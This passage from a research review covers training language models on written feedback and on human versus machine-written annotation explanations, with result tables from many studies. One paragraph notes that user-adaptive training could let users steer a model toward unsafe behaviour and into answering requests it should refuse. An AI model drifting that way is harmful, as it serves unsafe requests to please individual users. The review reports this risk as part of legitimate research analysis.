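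| Method | Change where the remark applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training on relevant requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

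C3PO produced 70% less unwanted change than putting the remark in the prompt, but also about a sixth less of the wanted change. The experiment used Mistral 7B, an old, small model, and a current one would probably be better at applying a remark in its prompt only where it is relevant. The experiment had no control trained on human ratings, so it doesn't show whether remarks are better than ratings.

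The remarks were also easier to interpret than much ordinary feedback. Stephan and colleagues designed each one to apply only in certain contexts, and they specify those contexts in the examples they print. If an annotator wrote only "too long" about one email, GPT-4 would have to guess whether other emails should be shorter too.

### Feedback in training but not in use

Most users want a good answer without having to criticize a draft first. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with feedback in between, mostly improved a model's second attempts. They tried two ways to improve the first attempt. In self-distillation, the model learns to give its improved second answer from the original question alone. In feedback modeling, it learns to predict the critique of its answer as an additional task.

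For self-distillation, Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts from the reward of each second attempt, made after feedback. If second attempts were compared only with one another, feedback good enough to make them all succeed would leave nothing to reinforce. With their method, if two of eight first attempts were right, a correct second attempt counts for 1 − 0.25, or 0.75.

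The table shows first-attempt results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | MATH500 | Story writing (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.2 |
| Scores only | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.8 |
| Two attempts with feedback | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.4 |
| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.8 |
| Feedback modeling | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.4 |

Song and colleagues also ran self-distillation with each critique replaced by a sentence that only marked the answer correct or incorrect. This worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn more from text than from a score. However, the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, not from people, and the learner had 8 billion. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge.

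Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model on written feedback without using scores. They point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a reward of 0.8. Their model learns to produce each answer given the question and the feedback that the answer received. A user can then ask for an answer that would earn the feedback "correct and compact", even if few training answers were both. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat strong methods that use scores, including GRPO. The model first trains on a fixed set of answers and their feedback, then on new answers it writes, which receive fresh feedback. Users could in principle provide this feedback, but it is easier to get from another model.

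*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) applies feedback modeling to conversation. An assistant drafts a reply, predicts how the user would respond, and can revise the draft before sending it. Real users see only the reply that is sent, so a simulated user responds to the discarded drafts.

### What users write back

Users already write a lot of feedback without being asked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, users tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1% of the messages were praise.

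Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its answers using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. In one control, the answers were rewritten without that message. In another, the model was trained only on a general reward model's scores. The first column shows the share of real users' requests on which an AI judge, imitating the user, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's.

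| Training | Real users' requests | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with users' feedback | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model's scores only | 47.9% | 77.0 | 64.4 |

Users' feedback added nearly 6 points on real users' requests but about 1 point or less on the general benchmarks, where training on scores did far better. The score-only version also kept generating new answers during training, which may explain part of its lead. The rewriting method also depended on scores, because it used a reward model to filter out bad rewrites and low-quality data. Without this filter, the gain on real users' requests fell from about 23 points to 2.5.

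Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so some users' complaints may have been about faults that the new answers didn't have.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports less encouraging results. The study used a stronger model to write new answers, either from scratch or using the real user's complaint. A reward model preferred the version that used the complaint only 19% of the time, or 48% when the complaint was included in the reward model's input. Training on the content of complaints helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones.

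Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the judges are at fault. They had Gemini 3 Flash add errors to good answers. For example, it removed the condition from a database command, so the command erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote feedback at three levels of detail, and two models then tried to improve the answers.

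| What the model was told | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is in effect a score-only control, and it accounts for about a third of the full benefit. Qwen3-8B gained most here from being told how to fix the mistake, whereas in Xu and colleagues' theory most of the benefit came from learning where the mistake was.

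Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases in which Gemini fixed the error only with feedback and asked a stronger Gemini model to choose between the two revisions. It chose the corrected one 54.6% of the time. Apparently, a model that can't find an error without help also tends to miss it when judging. This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, and it means an AI judge may undervalue the feedback that contains the most new information.

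The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Gemini resolved 89% of the complaints with real users' feedback and 70% without it, and the judge chose the successful revision only 34% of the time. But another AI model labeled which complaints were resolved, and its labels agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been good choices.

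Overgeneralization is also a problem with real users' replies. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan, but a model shouldn't learn from this to give everyone vegan recipes. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to screen the replies, it classified only 48% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from replies without writing a new answer. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the earlier answer:

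Aᵢ = log [P(word *i*, given the conversation and the reply) / P(word *i*, given the conversation)]

In one example, a user wanted a yes or no on whether water is wet and complained when the model answered in a full sentence. The complaint makes the extra words less probable, so training discourages them. If a word's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, A is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. A user reply unrelated to the answer should barely change the probabilities, so the model should learn very little from it.

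Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its score for following exact instructions from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers made it much worse on most benchmarks, so the gains didn't come from copying them. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no control trained on scores alone. Another useful control would swap users' replies between conversations, to check that the model learns from what they say.

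In a test with simulated users, the method also adapted a model to an individual user's taste within a few hundred exchanges. This adaptability is risky because a user could gradually steer a model toward unsafe behavior. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused, and a method that learns from users' replies could train the model to keep answering such requests.

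## Can machine-written explanations replace human ones?

Several of the experiments above used a language model for feedback, because a model can write a plausible explanation in seconds at almost no cost. What a project loses depends on which part of the annotator's work the model takes over.

| What the model does | What the person still provides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a label that a person chose | The label | The person had a different reason |
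| Chooses a label and explains it | Nothing | People would have judged the item differently |
| Expands a person's short note | The label and the note | The model adds points the person never had in mind |

(An annotator who secretly pastes in a chatbot's text is making the substitution in the top row without telling anyone.)

### Explaining labels that people chose

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, tested whether a model's explanations could stand in for those of experts. They used the same 341 sentence pairs as the earlier experiment with Mixtral and Llama 3, and the task was again to estimate how 100 crowdworkers had divided between entailment, neutral and contradiction. The method has three steps:

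1. A model reads a pair and lists every explanation it can find for each of the three labels.
2. The researchers check which labels the four VariErr experts gave. If three chose entailment and one chose neutral, they keep the three longest explanations for entailment and the longest one for neutral.
3. The same model reads the pair again, together with these labels and explanations, and estimates the crowd's shares.

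In a version without human labels, the researchers kept one explanation for each of the three labels. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from the crowd (lower is better) and the F1 score of a RoBERTa model trained on the estimates and tested on other pairs (higher is better).

| What the model received | Llama 3, distance | GPT-4o, distance | Llama 3, RoBERTa's score | GPT-4o, RoBERTa's score |
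|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence pair only | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.522 | 0.521 |
| Experts' labels and explanations | 0.250 | 0.207 | 0.616 | 0.617 |
| Experts' labels, model's explanations | 0.247 | 0.209 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| Model's explanations, no human labels | 0.278 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.561 |

It made little difference who wrote the explanations as long as the experts' labels were used, but the labels themselves mattered a lot. The experts' labels and explanations brought GPT-4o's estimates 0.056 closer to the crowd. The model's own explanations brought them 0.054 closer with the experts' labels and 0.021 closer without them. Llama 3 did worse with explanations generated without those labels than with no explanations, probably because one explanation per label suggests an even split.

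As in the earlier experiment, no prompt contained the labels alone, so it is unclear how much the explanations added. Chen, Peng and colleagues replaced the experts' explanations with ones Llama 3 had written for a different pair with the same label. The estimates became clearly worse, so the content matters. But an irrelevant explanation can mislead a model, so this is a harsher test than leaving the explanation out.

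A further check makes the tie between human and model explanations less impressive. One annotator read 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 of the pairs and judged whether each gave relevant support for a reasonable label. The researchers then replaced many of the human explanations with ones that this annotator had either accepted or rejected. The rejected explanations worked at least as well, with distances of 0.246 to 0.247, compared with 0.248 for the accepted ones. The researchers suggest that the rejected explanations were more varied. The differences are tiny and depend on one person's judgment, but if explanations that a reader rejects do this well, success on this task is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

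### Did the result hold on other data?

The 341 pairs also have labels from five crowdworkers who didn't explain them. RoBERTa scored 0.607 when trained on those labels alone, 0.645 when Llama 3 supplied explanations for them, and 0.653 when trained on the labels of all 100 crowdworkers. This is good evidence that the method works with ordinary labels, although the sentences were the same.

The researchers took new sentences from ANLI, a dataset whose creators paid people over three rounds to write examples that fool models. On the first round, RoBERTa scored 0.411 after training on the estimates Llama 3 made with model explanations, 0.400 with human explanations, and 0.402 after training on the experts' labels alone. On the later rounds, all three versions scored between 0.31 and 0.35, about the same as guessing among three labels. Model explanations matched human ones on ANLI, but neither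 kind clearly improved RoBERTa's scores over training on the labels alone.

### Models will defend almost any label

People usually explain only the labels they believe. Zuo and colleagues asked four models to explain all three labels for VariErr's 500 pairs and allowed them to decline when a label couldn't reasonably be justified. Three of the models explained an average of 3.00 labels per pair and the fourth explained 2.87, compared with 1.76 for the human experts.

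The researchers then had each model score its own explanations from 0 to 1 and discarded the low-scoring ones. Scores were high when a model saw one explanation at a time, averaging 0.85 for the larger Llama model, and fell to about 0.65 when it also saw the competing explanations. Of the 100 labels that even the best version of this check ranked as most suspicious, only 31 were ones that annotators had later withdrawn, compared with about 15 expected from a random ranking.

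The remaining labels were useful for predicting the crowdworkers' labels. BERT scored 0.621 when trained on those from the larger Llama model, compared with 0.584 when trained on the experts' original labels. This comes close to replacing annotators, but Zuo and colleagues chose the cutoffs partly by comparing the results with the 100 crowdworkers' labels, so the system still relied on people to show how much disagreement to expect.

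### Taking explanations from a model's reasoning

A model that has to defend a given label may invent a reason for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, avoided this by using models that reason at length before they answer. One question was whether Ash would feel relieved, accomplished or proud after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. DeepSeek R1 gave reasons for all three before choosing "accomplished". The researchers used a second model to extract the statements for and against each option, then matched each statement to the closest clause in the original reasoning to keep R1's own wording.

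Another model ranked the options with the help of these statements. The table shows how well its rankings matched people's, measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the ranking model received | VariErr | Social situations | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Human explanations | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Supporting statements from DeepSeek R1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
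| Supporting statements from QwQ | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The reasoning helped on all three datasets without any human labels, and the researchers report that it also beat explanations written directly for each label. The comparison with human explanations is harder to interpret. VariErr's explanations came paired with the experts' labels for the same items, which gave the ranking model extra votes. On the other two datasets, the human text was a few vague comments about questions that annotators found hard to judge.

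A model's written reasoning is more useful for choosing the most common label than for estimating how many people would disagree with it. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each of seven models the reasoning that the others had written. On one set of sentence pairs, the source of the reasoning accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy but only 8.7% of the variation in how far the predicted label shares were from the crowd's. The model that read the reasoning accounted for 83% of the variation in that distance.

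The 99.5% is close to automatic, since reasoning usually ends by stating an answer that the next model can copy. Six of the seven models came closer to the crowd after reasoning on these pairs, so the 8.7% doesn't mean that reasoning is useless for predicting disagreement. The 8.7% may partly reflect that the seven models reason so similarly that it hardly matters whose text the next one reads.

### How varied are the models' reasons?

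*LiTEx* compares the range of human and machine-written reasons for the same label. The researchers placed the explanations on a two-dimensional map of meaning, drew a boundary around the model's, and checked whether the human ones fell inside it. Given only the sentence pair and the label, three models covered all the human explanations for 1.7% to 4.0% of pairs. When also given descriptions and examples of *LiTEx*'s eight types of reason, they did so for 10.7% to 17.8%. The low totals are hard to interpret, because a two-dimensional map distorts distances and another three people might also rarely cover all the reasons the first three gave. The improvement is more informative, because it suggests that the models could produce more kinds of reasons than they did by default.

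Machine-written explanations can vary in wording and still be similar in meaning. In the study by Zuo and colleagues, the two larger models reused fewer three-word phrases than people did across several explanations of the same label. But the models' explanations were closer in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.58 to 0.60, compared with 0.53 for people.

Human and machine explanations differ more in how often they repeat phrases across items. For *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), annotators explained 1,000 short videos that look like nonsense but make a joke or a point. In one, someone cuts and tears sheets of paper in ways that stand for historical punishments. For 877 of the videos, the researchers checked how many of the three-word phrases in each explanation also appeared in explanations of other videos from the same source.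 Two sets of human explanations repeated 5.4% and 7.6% of their phrases, while eight models repeated 14.8% to 23.8%. Some of the human variety may come from having several authors, since five annotators had discussed the reference explanations.

The vocabulary also differed, with the models favoring words such as "video", "scene" and "person" and the annotators favoring "because", "supposedly" and "deliberately". Wang and colleagues conclude that models describe what is on the screen, while people write their inferences about what it means.

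The models may describe the scene more because they fail to interpret the joke than because of a stylistic habit. The best of the eight models matched the human interpretation in 61% of cases, and all eight were open models with at most 30 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably describe the scene less, though their explanations might still be repetitive.

Using several models may not add much variety. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models repeated themselves on open-ended prompts and resembled one another even more. Increasing the randomness of a model's output can add variety, but in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of metaphors, simulated writers came close to human diversity only by becoming less fluent. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression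 and Thought* (2025) argues that models approximate the center of human judgment and lose the variety in how people reason. Losing that variety is a serious problem for finding a minority's reasons, but matters much less for predicting what most people will say.

### Expanding a short note

A model can also keep the person's reason and improve the writing. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite people's explanations of how a pictured scene could lead to an unusual outcome. On a five-point scale of specificity, the originals averaged 2.29, explanations by a model alone 3.46, and the rewritten ones 3.63. About 71% of the originals were in the bottom two levels, compared with 11% after rewriting.

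Greater specificity is useful if the added detail is what the person meant, but the ratings don't measure that. GPT-4o could easily turn general praise, like the "Good response. I like it" from Wu's experiment, into a detailed paragraph about accuracy and structure, but every detail would come from GPT-4o rather than the annotator. The expanded version would also look more trustworthy than the original, so a developer would be less likely to notice that the annotator had given no reason. The obvious safeguard would be to show the annotator the expanded version.

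### Asking people to correct the model's guess

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a method around this kind of checking. Their models propose reasons for a choice, and the person who made the choice corrects them:

1. A language model writes reasons for choosing each side of many sample pairs, such as two actions in a moral dilemma or two movies.
2. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth.
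3. It compares options on each dimension, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into scores. This links each dimension to a direction in the embeddings of the options.
4. A person makes a choice and sees the three dimensions on which the options differ most, with a guess about each, such as that they like emotional depth. They can keep or remove each guess, or in another version move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

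The system then looks for preference weights θ that minimize

−Σ log P(choices) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

P is the Bradley-Terry probability, and θ̄ is the average of the person's corrected guesses. The constant μ sets how strongly the corrections affect the result, and λ keeps the weights small.

In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose movies, making 20 choices each. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the system's accuracy at predicting choices it hadn't learned from.

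| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dimensions, compared with random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding guesses that people kept or removed | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding guesses that people could adjust | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The top row shows that the model's general knowledge of why people choose things is useful. A standard statistical technique that finds the main ways options differ did about as well on movies but somewhat worse on dilemmas. The main advantage of the model's dimensions is that people can read and correct them.

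The corrections helped in three of the four cases, most of all when the system had data on only a few choices. They also took time that people might have spent making more choices. In the fourth case, people kept or removed guesses about their taste in movies and preferred the resulting summary, although it predicted their choices no better. A person's approval of a machine-written reason is therefore weak evidence that the reason is true of them.

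Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced dimensions for chatbot answers, such as conciseness and depth, but didn't test them with participants. Those dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and movies, so the method may work less well on the kind of data that reward models use.

### A guess at someone else's reasons

Two annotators called the LiveNLI pair about winter and summer a contradiction for different reasons. A model given the pair and the label "contradiction" could write either explanation, but nothing in that input shows which reason each annotator had. Its explanation is a guess at the annotator's reasons, which can add the model's knowledge but no new evidence about the annotator. Treating the guess as evidence is circular, because the developer would be learning about the annotator from the model's assumptions.

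Suppose R is the person's real reason, X the item and L the label, and a model writes the explanation M from X and L alone. Then for an ideal reader who already knows everything the model knows,

H(R | X, L, M) = H(R | X, L)

A machine-written explanation doesn't change an ideal reader's uncertainty about the reason. Real readers aren't ideal, so it can still help a weaker model, or help the same model by letting it work through the problem in writing.

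*A Rose by Any Other Name* fits this argument. Llama 3 and GPT-4o were given their own explanations, so the text gave them no new information. Only the experts' labels did, and the estimates got worse without them. Chen, Peng and colleagues also measured how far Llama 3's estimates were from those it made with human explanations. The distance was 0.068 with no explanations, 0.067 with unguided model explanations, and 0.021 with model explanations selected using the experts' labels. The target was the share of the crowd that chose each label, which describes people in general, and a model can learn a lot about people in general from its training data. A tie between model and human explanations on that target therefore doesn't show that the model had recovered the four experts' reasons.

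Annotators' mistakes are a clearer test of whether machine-written explanations can replace human ones. One VariErr annotator defended an entailment label with only "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which showed that the label had no real argument behind it. A model would probably have written a plausible defense of the label and hidden the mistake.

The strongest objection is that people also guess at their own reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale isn't evidence of why someone made a decision, and it gives the same warning about human reports. If annotators only reconstruct their reasons from what is in front of them, a model with the same material might do just as well. But when Wu swapped people's answers, most of the traceable justifications still matched the answer they had really chosen, which suggests that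 annotators do more than reconstruct. A model that saw only the swapped answer would have justified that answer nearly every time.

The argument applies only to models that have nothing else from the person. Chen, Hong and colleagues trained models on an annotator's past labels and explanations, which are evidence of that annotator's habits but not of the reason for a new label. The corrections in *From Weights to Words* are new evidence because the person supplies them. However, a click on a plausible guess is weaker evidence than a reason in the person's own words.

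Researchers could test the argument by using a person's explanation to predict their next label. Annotators would label and explain a pair, then label an edited version of it. If the statement about summer became "I love summer", the annotator who had guessed that people who hate winter love summer should switch to entailment, while the one who had objected to the change of season probably wouldn't. One model would predict each annotator's new label from their first label and their explanation, and a second model would use a machine-written explanation instead. Both annotators gave the original pair the same label, so the second model would have no basis for distinguishing them.
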